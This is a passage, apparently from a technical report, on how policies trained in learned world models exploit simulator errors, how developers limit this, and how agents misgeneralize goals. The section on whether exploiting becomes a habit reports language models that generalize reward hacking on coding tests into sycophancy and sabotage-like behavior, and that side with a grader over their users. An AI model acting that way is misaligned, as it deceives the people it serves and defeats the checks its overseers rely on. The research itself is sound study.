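A developer could test for such cues with a setup based on NVIDIA's two drives on the Garden State Parkway. Two rollouts would start from the same frames of an empty highway, with goal frames in the left lane for one and in the right lane for the other. The policy would receive neither the goal frames nor an instruction to change lanes. If its steering commands differ between the two rollouts before the scenes visibly do, the generated images contain a trace of the goal, and the policy has learned to use it.

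## Why training finds and exploits the simulator's errors

PilotNet's networks used flaws that were already in their images. A policy trained by reinforcement learning can also cause flaws through its actions, such as a generated cup jumping into the gripper. Training searches for high predicted returns, and some of the highest predictions are wrong. Model exploitation occurs when training in the learned world model favors one policy over another that would do better in the real environment.

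Picking the policy with the highest estimated success rate favors policies that the world model overestimates, even when its errors are random. Suppose 1,000 policies would each pick up a real cup half the time, and the model estimates each success rate with a random error of typically 5 percentage points. The policy with the highest estimate will appear to succeed about 66 percent of the time. With a million policies, the best will appear to succeed about 74 percent of the time, though it is no better than the others. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. In this example, the only consequence is that the chosen policy performs worse than predicted. The curse is harmful when the model makes its largest errors on bad policies, for example by showing a lifted cup whenever the gripper closes on the air beside it. A wide enough search will find such a policy and rank it above the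 ones that work.

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measured the effect in planning with simulated robots. At each step, the planner takes a plan from a policy that imitates demonstrations, scores 256 variations on it with a learned reward model and carries out a weighted average of them. A temperature setting controls how much more weight the best-scoring plans get. The planner could test its plans in an exact copy of the environment, so every failure came from the reward model.

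In one task, the robot had to open a drawer. The reward model had learned from 300 pairs of clips that one of the researchers compared blind. When the researcher preferred one clip, that preference matched the true ranking 97.6 percent of the time. The drawer opened in all 20 runs with gentle search but in none of the 20 with harder search, although the imitating policy alone opened it in all 10 of its runs. A planner that used the true reward did better than the imitating policy, so search itself wasn't the problem. Bakshi and Bose found that the effect persisted when they replaced the exact environment with a learned model.

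They also work out how much gain a planner can count on in the worst case. If it draws N plans and carries out the one with the top score, the guaranteed gain over the average plan is

(top score − average score) − σ√(N−1)

where σ is how much the scorer's error varies from plan to plan. For 256 plans, √(N−1) is about 16, while the top of 256 normally distributed scores is typically only 2.8 standard deviations above the average. The error therefore has to vary less than about 18 percent as much as the scores before any gain is certain. Drawing more plans makes this worse, because √N grows much faster than the top score.

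### Fireballs that vanished

The first clear case in a learned world model came from Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 experiment with Doom. Monsters at one end of a room throw fireballs at the agent, which can move left, move right or stay put. Its reward is the number of steps it survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 rollouts of an agent that moved at random. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. They then trained a policy with only 1,088 weights on these predictions, using an evolution strategy, which tries many slightly different sets of weights and moves toward those that keep the agent alive longest.

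In early experiments, the agent moved in a way that kept the monsters from firing at all during some rollouts. When a fireball began to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving in a certain way, which is impossible in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which agents exploited flawed rewards and bugs, lists this one under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game."

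Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually works by reaching situations unlike the recordings, where the model is wrong. Unusually, their policy also received the predicting network's internal memory as an input, which is a little like playing a game while reading the game engine's memory. It could therefore learn which moves pushed that memory into a state that produced no fireballs.

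They then varied the temperature, which here controls how random the generated game is, and tested each resulting policy in the real game:

| Temperature during practice | Average survival in the generated game (steps) | Average survival in the real game (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

For comparison, a random policy survived for 210 steps in the real game, and an average above 750 counted as solving it.

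At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never fired, so almost any behavior earned a nearly perfect score. Training had nothing to select for, and the policy needed no trick. At higher temperatures, the same moves no longer led reliably to the same result, which probably stopped tricks that depended on steering the network's memory precisely from working. The policy trained at 1.15 survived longer in the real game than in the generated one, where fireballs moved erratically and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason. At 1.30, the generated game was too hard for the policy to learn as much. Survival times varied widely between rollouts, so the exact best temperature is uncertain, but the increase in survival time from 196 to 868 is very unlikely to be chance.

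### When a model puts two policies in the wrong order

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Stanford, defines exploitation as a reversed preference. Write J(π) for the average discounted reward of a policy π in the real environment and Ĵ(π) for its average in the learned model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

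J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

In the example of the arm that learned to snatch at cups in a simulated world that showed most failures as successes, π is the careful approach and π′ is snatching. The definition depends only on how the policies are ranked, so even a model with very small errors can be exploitable.

By the main theorem, any pair of models is exploitable if the set of policies is rich enough, unless one of the models is trivial or the two are equivalent. A model is trivial if every policy scores the same in it, as nearly happened in Doom at a temperature of 0.10. Two models are equivalent if they rank all policies identically. A set of policies is rich enough if it contains some policy and every slightly altered version of it, where an alteration can change the probability of any action in any situation.

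To see why, consider small changes to one policy's action probabilities. One direction of change raises the real return fastest, and one raises the predicted return fastest. If these directions differ, some change raises the predicted return and lowers the real one. A small step along that change and a small step back then give two policies whose predicted returns are in the wrong order. This can be avoided only if the directions coincide at every policy in the region. But both returns are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, so if the directions coincide throughout even a small region, the two returns must rank all policies identically everywhere. That would make the models equivalent, a case the theorem excludes.

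The result still holds if we consider only the policies within a fixed margin of the best one, however small the margin, or only policies that almost always choose the same action in the same situation.

The definition adapts Skalse and colleagues' 2022 definition of reward hacking, replacing the two reward functions with two models of the world. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that shows the difference between reward hacking and exploiting a model's errors. A four-legged robot had to push a cube into a soccer goal. In the learned world model, the reward was 1 for frames that resembled demonstrations of the task and 10 for frames with the cube at the goal. One policy learned to repeatedly approach the cube and back away, collecting a reward of 1 each time. This relies on a loophole in the reward,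 not on a false prediction, so it would work just as well with a real cube.

If a wrong model reverses the ranking of two policies, a wrong reward function could do the same in the real world by favoring whatever the exploiting policy does more often. But a wrong model can't produce every reversal that a wrong reward can. If a robot is rewarded for pressing the green button and not the red one, whatever the situation, no error in the predicted frames can change which policy is better. Wrong models are harder to deal with, though, when a designer compares only a finite list of policies. In that case there is almost always an imperfect reward function that reverses none of their rankings. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows by counterexample that the same conditions don't guarantee an imperfect model that does this, and leaves open which conditions would.

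### How far ahead an imperfect model is safe

The theorem counts a reversal even if it is worth a millionth of a reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore introduces a tolerance, ε, and counts a reversal only if the two policies differ by more than ε both in the real environment and in the model. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the safe horizon is

H = [(1+ε) + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

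Here δ is the worst-case model error, the largest difference between the model's probability and the true probability for any event at the next step, in any situation and after any action. If the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is at most H, no pair of policies has a reversal larger than ε.

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the square root is 20 and H is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. For a robot arm that acts ten times a second, that is 1.1 seconds.

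An invented example, based on the proof that the formula can't be improved, shows how small errors add up. A robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it holds a tray. A grip on the left never slips, and a grip on the right has a 1 percent chance of slipping at each step. The model swaps these probabilities, so each is off by 0.01. Over an effective horizon of 11 steps, the left grip is worth 11 and the right grip 10, but the model values the left at 10 and the right at 11. With a longer horizon, the difference between the grips would be greater than 1.

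A minute in Genie at 24 frames per second is 1,440 steps. If the tolerance is 10 percent of the maximum return, ε is 144. Solving the formula for δ gives 1/(9 × 1,439), or about 0.00008, so the model may be wrong by no more than about one part in 13,000. The same calculation for other horizons gives:

| Effective horizon | Largest model error that keeps reversals within 10 percent of the maximum return |
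|---|---|
| 10 steps (γ = 0.9) | 0.012 |
| 100 steps (γ = 0.99) | 0.0011 |
| 333 steps (γ = 0.997, as in Dreamer 4) | 0.0003 |
| 1,440 steps (a minute in Genie) | 0.00008 |

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 made the careful approach to the cup worthwhile. It also requires the world model to be about eleven times as accurate for the same guarantee.

These figures are a poor guide to how any particular model will behave. The theory assumes a finite number of states and actions and a policy that observes the full state, whereas Genie's agents see only camera frames. A small neural network can't adjust its behavior separately in every situation, so the theorem about rich policy sets doesn't strictly apply to it. The worst-case error also includes situations the policy never enters and details that don't matter. If each image counts as a state, even slightly wrong wood grain on a table could push δ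 close to 1. H is then only about 1 + ε, which allows hardly any planning ahead when the tolerance is small.

Beyond the safe horizon, a large reversal is possible but not certain, and the theorem does not imply that training will find one. Dreamer 4, for example, trained with an effective horizon of 333 steps in a model that was almost certainly wrong by more than 0.0003 somewhere, yet the training still improved its play in the real Minecraft.

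### Exploits on physical robots

Amigo and colleagues trained a policy for a Unitree G1 humanoid to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it. The policy learned from scratch, without demonstrations, in a world model trained on 16.5 hours of the robot's recordings, and it exploited the model's errors. In one exploit, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the generated box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed some distance away and the box slid toward it, pulled by what the team calls an "invisible force." They ran the exploiting policies on the real robot and used the recordings to correct the model. This took seven rounds, which suggests that each correction left other errors to find. The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts.

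Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) report more mixed results in *PlayWorld*. They trained one world model on recordings of a robot arm playing with objects unsupervised, and others on recordings of the arm under human control. The policies first learned to imitate 5 to 10 demonstrations. During practice, they froze each policy and trained only a small network that chooses the random noise from which the policy generates each movement. A reward model scored progress on the task. Practice in the world model trained on play raised success rates on the real robot by up to 65 percent.

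In several runs with the comparison models, the policy partly collapsed into exploiting false predictions, making movements that earned a high reward in the model but were poor or nonsensical on a real table. Yet the resulting policies often still worked well on the real robot. Yin and colleagues suggest that the policy also learned useful things from the model, and that some of its false lessons were about avoiding failures that real objects don't produce. The real robot never reached the situations where those lessons would have mattered.

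When policies practiced in the model for too long, they kept improving there while their success on the real robot fell. The problem was worst when a policy kept returning to a narrow set of imagined states with high rewards.

These observations are valuable because few researchers report how a policy that exploits the simulator's errors behaves on hardware. But Yin and colleagues don't say how many of these policies transferred well, and their explanations are hypotheses. They also ran only 20 real attempts per version of a policy, so two versions with middling success rates would have to differ by about 30 percentage points for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance.

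*GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, between two versions of a world model, one of which was corrected to make its physics more accurate. Across four tasks on a real robot, practice in the corrected version raised the success rate by 20 percentage points. This was 12 points more than practice in the uncorrected version, which implies that the uncorrected version still raised it by 8. In simulated tests, the uncorrected version ranked a successful sequence of actions above a failed one only 71 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for the corrected one. Practice in a world model can apparently improve a robot's performance even when the model gets many of these comparisons wrong.

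### What decides whether an exploit does harm

Two equally false predictions can do different amounts of harm, and an error does more harm when it replaces a skill that the robot needs. If the generated cup jumps into the gripper during every grasp, a policy that relies on the jump will fail with every real cup. If the generated cup instead falls over whenever the arm approaches from the left, the policy learns to approach from the right, which barely affects how well it handles real cups.

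The benefit of further practice also changes as practice goes on. Bakshi and Bose prove a simple rule for a planner that gives each plan a weight proportional to exp(ηĴ), where η measures how hard it searches:

dE[J]/dη = Cov(J, Ĵ)

The covariance on the right is taken over plans, weighted by how much the planner currently favors them. Searching harder improves the real return as long as the higher-scoring plans among those it already favors are really better, and starts to do harm when they no longer are. An average over all recordings can't reveal this change, because most recordings look nothing like the plans the planner currently favors.

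A similar process would explain why practice in *PlayWorld* first helped and later hurt. Early on, attempts to fold a towel differ in obvious ways. Some miss the towel, and the world model's predictions distinguish these from the ones that grip it. Later, nearly every attempt looks successful in the model, and most of the remaining differences in predicted reward are errors, which further updates then select for. Yin and colleagues didn't measure this covariance, and a policy update isn't the same as reweighting a fixed set of plans, so this explanation is only plausible.

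A policy's freedom to try strange behavior probably matters too. The humanoid's policy was trained from scratch and could discover that holding a hand far from the box made the simulated box move. A frozen policy that imitates demonstrations would seldom hold its hand there, whatever noise the small network chose. But the two projects used different robots, tasks and amounts of data, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

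Long rollouts increase the risk. *WoVR* (2026) describes how drift in a rollout that starts from the beginning of a task can end in a false success, which pulls the policy toward hallucinated outcomes. Many systems make this worse by giving one reward at the end of a rollout and crediting every action in it, as Liu and colleagues do. If the model shows a lifted cup after 30 movements when the real cup would have slipped at the tenth, the update makes all 30 movements more likely.

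### Whether exploiting becomes a habit

A policy that has learned one exploit might carry over only that trick, or it might have learned to look for flaws wherever it is. The second is very unlikely for the Doom policy, because the evolution strategy did all the searching and the policy only turned inputs into moves. In a new game with different flaws, its 1,088 weights would produce the same reactions as before, without any search for new flaws.

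There is a possibility between these two, which is that an agent learns to exploit flaws shared by many worlds generated by the same model. Such shared flaws are likely. For example, objects in Genie 4 can change when the user moves around a lot, so a hypothetical agent looking for a lollipop might learn to turn away and back until one appeared. This could work in thousands of different Genie worlds without the agent representing anything about simulators, but it would not make a lollipop appear in a real candy store.

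Evidence for a more general habit comes from language models:

- In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to cheat in one test environment also cheated on other programming problems, though less often on the harder ones.
- In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, although nothing rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised the gaming of coding tests from 4.2 to 28.3 percent.
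- The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a study of a company's actual training setup, in which models that had learned to hack coding tasks later showed behavior resembling sabotage.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), of Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They gave each version the belief that its grader rewarded one thing while its users wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), argues that reinforcement learning might have this effect because finding out what the grader rewards is a reliable strategy under almost any reward function, while a particular trick works only under some.

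Other results suggest that the habit of exploiting flaws is less uniform. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes two language models that were trained on examples of exploits and then tested on 13 new types. When asked to look for exploits, both found about 35 percent of them. Without that request, one model still exploited about 25 percent of the time and the other less than 5 percent, so models that are similarly able to find flaws can differ in how often they use them. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied the related claim that training on narrow bad behavior makes a model misbehave broadly. They reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data.

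None of these experiments involved an agent with a body, and neither *PlayWorld* nor the humanoid project tested whether a policy that had learned to exploit one simulator would exploit a different one more quickly. The language-model results are most relevant to agents like SIMA 2 and to vision-language-action models, which build on the same kind of network and can follow instructions about tasks they haven't seen. The results provide little evidence about a small policy that controls one arm.

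*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes general reward-seeking more likely to emerge. If this applied to embodied agents, an endless supply of generated worlds would have the drawback of encouraging reward-seeking. Each particular trick would work less often, but seeking whatever the reward model scores highly would work in every world.

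To test whether a policy can learn a habit of exploiting simulator flaws, researchers could train one copy of it in a simulator with a deliberate flaw until it exploits the flaw, and train another copy for just as long in the same simulator without the flaw. They would then train both copies in a simulator with a different flaw and count how many updates each needed to find it. A conventional physics engine suits this test well because its developers can insert a flaw and know the correct outcome. If the first copy found the second flaw faster, it might only have learned to explore more, so the researchers would also need to train both copies on a task with a hidden but legitimate reward. If the first copy was faster at finding the flaw but no faster at finding the legitimate reward, that would be good evidence of a habit.

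## Methods that limit exploitation of the simulator

Two of the remedies described so far have the drawback of restricting the policy even where the simulator is right. Ha and Schmidhuber made the generated Doom more random so that tricks stopped working reliably, and comma.ai limited how much information its driving policy could get from each image. Other methods try to act only where the simulator is probably wrong. Developers can lower the reward there, keep rollouts short enough that errors don't build up, or run the policy in the real environment and retrain the world model on the resulting data.

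### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, introduced a widely used penalty for policies that learn entirely from existing recordings. It replaces the reward r with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u estimates the world model's error in predicting what follows action a in situation s, and λ sets the penalty per unit of estimated error.

Take the robot arm that learned to snatch at cups in a world that showed most failures as successes, and treat each way of reaching for the cup as a single action. That world overstated the success rate of snatching by 0.40 and that of the careful approach by 0.08. If u equals these errors and λ is 0.5, the predicted values of 0.81 and 0.72 become:

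- snatching: 0.81 − 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.61
- careful approach: 0.72 − 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.68

Training now favors the careful approach, as it would for any λ above about 0.28. But if λ is above about 9, even the careful approach has a negative value, so the arm does best by not moving.

Yu and colleagues prove that if u is never smaller than the model's true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalized return in the model is never higher than its real return. The λ in this proof can make the penalty very strict. If the reward at each step can be anything up to 1, λ is γ/(1−γ), or 99 when γ = 0.99, so an estimated error of 0.01 subtracts 0.99 from the reward, almost the most a step can give. In practice, they estimated u by training several networks, each of which predicted a range of next states, and using the width of the widest range. This estimate was not guaranteed to be at least as large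 as the true error, so they chose λ by hand.

The penalty helped a great deal in one task that the recordings didn't show. A simulated four-legged "ant" had to run at an angle after its model had learned from recordings of running straight ahead. It scored 2,531 with the penalty and 14 with the same kind of training without it. The penalty discourages a policy from relying on a poor model but doesn't improve the model, and the method did badly on some recordings with little variety. On recordings of a half-trained walking robot, it scored 18, while a method that kept the policy close to the recorded behavior scored 81.

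### Errors that all the models share

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods of this kind typically estimate u by disagreement. Developers train several models that differ in their random starting weights or in which recordings they receive, and measure how far apart the predictions are. The prediction of model i can be written as

predictionᵢ = truth + b + eᵢ

where b is an error that every model makes and eᵢ is an error peculiar to model i. Disagreement measures only the eᵢ, because adding the same b to every prediction doesn't move them apart. If the recordings contain no failed grasps, all the models will probably learn that grasps succeed. Their disagreement is then close to zero for both snatching and the careful approach, and snatching stays ahead whatever the value of λ. In the merging example, every model would overestimate by the same amount how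 often the other driver yields.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, measured an error shared by three predictors that used the same image encoder. In their simulated task, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. When they made the floor slippery, so that the block slid on after a push, the error in its predicted position rose to 2.79 times the usual size, but disagreement among the predictors fell to 0.77 times its usual level. A lighting change that did not affect the block's movement raised disagreement by 13 percent. The predictors hardly used the block's past motion, which was the only evidence that the floor had changed.

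Khan and Šiljak argue that more varied starting weights wouldn't help, because a predictor's uncertainty estimate can't cover something the predictor doesn't model. They trained their predictors for only about 5 percent as many steps as the original model, but the original didn't model the block's motion either. They didn't train a policy, so it is unknown how often one would exploit such an omission.

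Disagreement among the predictors can also fade as a rollout goes on. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied the type of world model that earlier Dreamer agents used, on simulated tasks such as running and hopping. Rollouts that began in unfamiliar states tended to drift back toward familiar ones, where the predictors agreed with one another even though the real environment would have reached different states. When the familiar states also had high rewards, the model overestimated the return.

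The evidence is more encouraging for models that predict joint positions and speeds instead of images. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the MOPO penalty to train policies for real robots. Singh's *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested the released model of a four-legged robot and found that disagreement ranked its errors very well, with a correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps. But the errors were much larger than the disagreement implied. Only 4.6 percent of them fell within one standard deviation, compared with an expected share of about 68 percent.

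Part of the reason is that the released code gives all five predictors their average prediction as the input for the next step, which keeps them from drifting apart. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own output, the figure rose to 33 percent. Raising λ can correct a constant underestimate, but this one grows with the length of the rollout. Singh didn't measure how much the underestimate harms a policy.

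### Scoring hallucinations in generated video

Training five copies of a large video model is expensive, so some systems look for errors in the output of a single model. In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) regenerate each rollout that appears to succeed, using the same actions but new random noise. They discard the rollout if the second video shows a failure. If the model shows a certain failed grasp as a success 30 percent of the time, the replay catches 70 percent of these false successes. If the model shows the grasp as a success every time, the replay catches none, so it has the same weakness as disagreement between copies. The replay also requires a second rollout for every apparent success.

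In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead compared the world model's output with real recordings. They gave the model recorded robot actions, had it generate the resulting video eight frames at a time, and scored each group of frames for image quality and for how closely its depth, motion and content matched the real recording. They then trained a separate network to predict the combined score without the real frames, which don't exist when a policy practices in the world model. Because the training scores come from real recordings, this network can in principle recognize an error that every copy of the world model would make.

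During practice, the network gives each group of frames a hallucination score H between 0 and 1, and the reward becomes

R̂ = (1 − αH) · R

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The policy update, called GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose one attempt is a genuine success with H = 0.1, another is a hallucinated success with H = 0.8, and a third fails. With α = 0.3, their rewards are 0.97, 0.76 and 0. The average is 0.58, so the update still reinforces the hallucinated success. With α = 1, the rewards are 0.90, 0.20 and 0, the average is 0.37, and the update discourages it. The rule can't rescue a real success that the model wrongly shows as a failure, since its reward is zero to begin with.

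People labeled 50 groups of generated frames to test the network, which had a ranking score of 0.94. Ranking by image quality alone scored 0.31, worse than guessing, which means the hallucinated frames tended to look better than the accurate ones.

The effect on policies was smaller. Chen and colleagues trained policies on three groups of LIBERO tasks. The average success rate rose from 48.7 to 63.7 percent with the penalty and to 60.9 percent without it. Most of the difference came from tasks that vary the arrangement of the objects, where the penalty added 8 points. On tasks that vary the goal, the penalty lowered success from 64.0 to 61.6 percent, though a stronger penalty, with α = 1, raised it to 66.2. A developer therefore has to tune α for the task, which requires tests in the real environment. On a physical G1 robot, the policy trained with the penalty succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts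 and one trained without it succeeded in 29 of 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### A fixed first frame and later starting points

*WoVR* is designed to produce fewer faulty rollouts, whereas a penalty leaves them uncorrected. Its world model is a video generator with 5 billion parameters, adapted to take robot actions as input. For each prediction, it receives the four latest frames, which show how things are moving, and the first frame of the episode, which always comes from a real recording and keeps the layout of the table from drifting. After 512 frames, the distance from real images, measured by FID, was 37 with the fixed first frame and 74 without it. During training, the developers also add a little noise to the recent frames so that the model learns to work from imperfect images like those it generates.

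The fixed frame can also cause errors. Wang and colleagues found that in unfamiliar scenes their model kept putting objects back where they started, an error they call first-frame ghosting. A cup the robot had moved might reappear in its old place and mislead the model that judges success. They reduce this by adding progressively more noise to the first frame as the rollout continues. A picture of one table would also be little use to a robot that walks into another room, and *WoVR* lists mobile robots among the cases that need more work.

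*WoVR* also starts some rollouts partway through a task, from recorded frames just before the point where the policy usually fails. Suppose each group of generated frames has a 2 percent chance of containing a serious error. A rollout that reaches the critical grasp after 25 groups has about a 40 percent chance of containing such an error by then. If it starts only 5 groups before the grasp, the chance is about 10 percent. Like the safe horizon in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, starting later limits the number of steps over which errors can accumulate.

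Later starts require recordings that reach the critical moment, and the developers must choose that moment for each task. The method also does not address errors in the grasp itself, such as a cup that jumps into the gripper. When the developers removed the later starts, the average success rate on two groups of LIBERO tasks fell modestly, from 82.5 to 79.7 percent.

### Retraining on the improved policy

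As a policy improves, it does things that the original recordings don't contain. *WoVR* therefore alternates between practice and recording. It first trains the world model on 1,500 attempts by the starting policy. The policy practices in this model, then makes 1,000 new attempts in the real environment. *WoVR* retrains the world model on these attempts, and practice continues.

They also tested whether the new recordings help because they show the improved policy or just because there is more data. With only the first 1,500 attempts, the average success rate on the same two groups of tasks was 75.8 percent. Adding 1,000 attempts by the starting policy raised it to 77.5 percent, while adding 1,000 by the improved policy raised it to 82.5 percent. This is good evidence that a world model needs recordings of what the current policy does.

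Before the retraining, the training curves could show success in the generated world still rising while success in the real environment lagged behind, much as happened when *PlayWorld*'s policies practiced for too long. After the retraining, the two curves were more consistent with each other.

### How much *WoVR* improves a policy

The main test used four groups of ten LIBERO tasks. One group varies the arrangement of objects, one varies the objects, one varies the goal, and one contains longer tasks. The "real" environment was LIBERO's own simulator, not a physical robot. The starting policy was a vision-language-action model trained to imitate one demonstration of each task. Every training method could then make 2,500 attempts per group in the "real" environment. WMPO is an earlier method that also trains a policy in a learned world model.

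| Training after one demonstration per task | Arrangement | Objects | Goal | Long tasks | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 36.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 | 40.5 |
| Directly in the real environment | 66.6 | 45.2 | 52.2 | 14.6 | 44.6 |
| WMPO | 67.8 | 65.4 | 56.6 | 13.8 | 50.9 |
| *WoVR* | 84.2 | 80.8 | 77.4 | 35.8 | 69.5 |

Direct training improved the policy only slightly because 2,500 attempts are few for this kind of reinforcement learning. A world model trained on the same number of attempts can generate many more. WMPO brought no improvement on the long tasks, as expected if errors built up until its rollouts were useless. *WoVR* more than doubled the success rate on those tasks, but the policy still failed almost two-thirds of the time.

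The methods that limit exploitation don't explain all of *WoVR*'s lead over WMPO, which used a smaller video generator. The lead averaged 15.9 points on the first two groups of tasks, and 10.9 points remained when *WoVR*'s world model learned only from the starting policy's attempts. The better video model, the fixed frame and the later starts together must explain most of the lead.

The size of the improvement also seems to depend on other details of the training. Chen and colleagues rebuilt *WoVR* without the retraining step and reached 49.6 percent on the tasks that vary the objects, after 200 training steps. *WoVR* itself reports 77.2 percent without retraining, from almost the same starting point.

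A policy that had imitated the full set of demonstrations had less room to improve. Practice in *WoVR* raised its average success rate from 88.1 to 96.0 percent, eliminating about two thirds of its failures. The rate reached 92.4 percent with WMPO and 89.7 percent with direct training.

The developers then ran tests on two physical robot arms, giving each method 30 attempts at each of three tasks per arm. On the Franka Panda, average success rose from 51.1 to 80.0 percent, compared with 64.5 percent for WMPO. With 90 attempts per method, this lead is unlikely to be due to chance. On the less precise AgileX Piper, success rose from 15.5 to 28.9 percent, compared with 18.9 percent for WMPO, but this lead is less certain. After training, the Piper folded a towel in only 6 of 30 attempts, up from 3.

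### Other systems that update both

Hou and colleagues describe developing policies and world models together as a recent direction in robot learning. In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) put more effort into the first set of recordings, collecting about 50 successes and 50 near misses for each new task. In a near miss, a small error in the gripper's position causes a failure. The world model learns to predict the reward as well as the frames. In tests on three sets of clips, the generated video showed the correct outcome 90 to 92 percent of the time. This fell to between 54 and 66 percent without the near misses, and to between 68 and 80 percent without the reward prediction.

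The system then went through two rounds of practice, with new recordings of the policy made between them. On a physical robot, success at placing a cup on a plate rose from 13.3 percent to 36.7 percent after the first round and 50.0 percent after the second. Success at pushing a cube into a dustpan rose from 26.7 percent to 40.0 percent and then 53.3 percent. Each figure comes from 30 attempts. The improvement over both rounds is clear, but the second round added only four successes per task, which could be due to chance.

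After the first round, the policy had learned to exploit the world model by moving in front of the cube, a movement the model didn't simulate accurately. The new recordings corrected the model, and the policy trained in the second round was more precise. Liu and colleagues start each round from the original policy, which imitates demonstrations, so they discarded the policy that had learned the exploit and never tested whether further training would have removed it. Starting again is probably safer, since an exploit might survive in situations that the new training doesn't cover.

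The time and hardware required are moderate for a laboratory. Practice takes 25 to 35 hours per task, and adapting the world model takes about four hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The video becomes too blurry after about 300 frames, so the researchers left out LIBERO's long tasks.

*VLAW* (2026) applies the same idea to the Ctrl-World model. It retrains the model on real attempts, including failures, to correct its overly optimistic predictions. It also continues training on the large original robot dataset so that the model doesn't overfit to the few new recordings.

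Joint updating corrects mistakes that disagreement can miss, because it uses real outcomes to correct the simulator. But it requires running a policy in the real world that may be exploiting the simulator, which is acceptable with a cube and a dustpan but not with a car in traffic. Each round also corrects only the errors that the policy has already run into, and the humanoid that learned to lift a box by its handle needed seven rounds. The method is hard to apply to Genie, because its invented worlds have no real counterpart in which to make new recordings.

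### What these methods protect

The penalties, later starts and retraining all aim to make a policy's success in the generated world carry over to the real environment. They are meant to preserve task success and can influence the policy's other tendencies only indirectly. For instance, an uncertainty penalty makes a policy prefer situations that the model predicts well, but this doesn't necessarily make the policy careful. If the recordings contain many glasses falling off tables, the model may predict the fall accurately, and the policy then receives almost no penalty for knocking over a glass.

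These methods also don't determine which goal the agent has learned. Suppose the cup is the only red object in every practice scene, and one policy has learned to pick up cups while another has learned to pick up red things. Both earn the same reward in the generated world and in a real copy of each scene. Neither exploits an error in the simulator, so making the world model perfect wouldn't separate them. Their behavior would differ in a scene with a blue cup and a red knife, where the second policy would pick up the knife.

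## How the choice of worlds shapes what the agent pursues

A robot arm that has practiced only with red cups may pick up a red knife because it learned to pursue red objects instead of cups. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means competently pursuing, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Developers can prevent it by adding a blue cup to the practice scenes, but only if they realize that color matters. The main experiments on the problem measure how many such scenes are needed and test whether a program can find them without being told in advance what to look for.

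### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game in which a program generates every level. The agent starts on the left and dodges enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the right end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still dodged the enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

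Much of this would not have been visible from the success rate alone, because an agent that simply moves right often gets the coin on the way. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that in a later replication with 100,000 training levels, the agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.1 percent of levels, compared with 55.5 percent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

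Langosco and colleagues also let agents walk through the wall at the end. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it kept going right. Yet its value estimate, which predicts the reward still to come, was highest just before the wall, and adding a coin did not clearly change it. The policy and the value estimate had learned different wrong goals from the same rewards.

Another of their experiments closely resembles the red knife case. An agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time. The reward had been correct in every training level, but no level had separated color from shape, so the network's own biases determined which one the agent followed. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up wrong goals that are easier to learn than the right one, or that give more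 frequent feedback.

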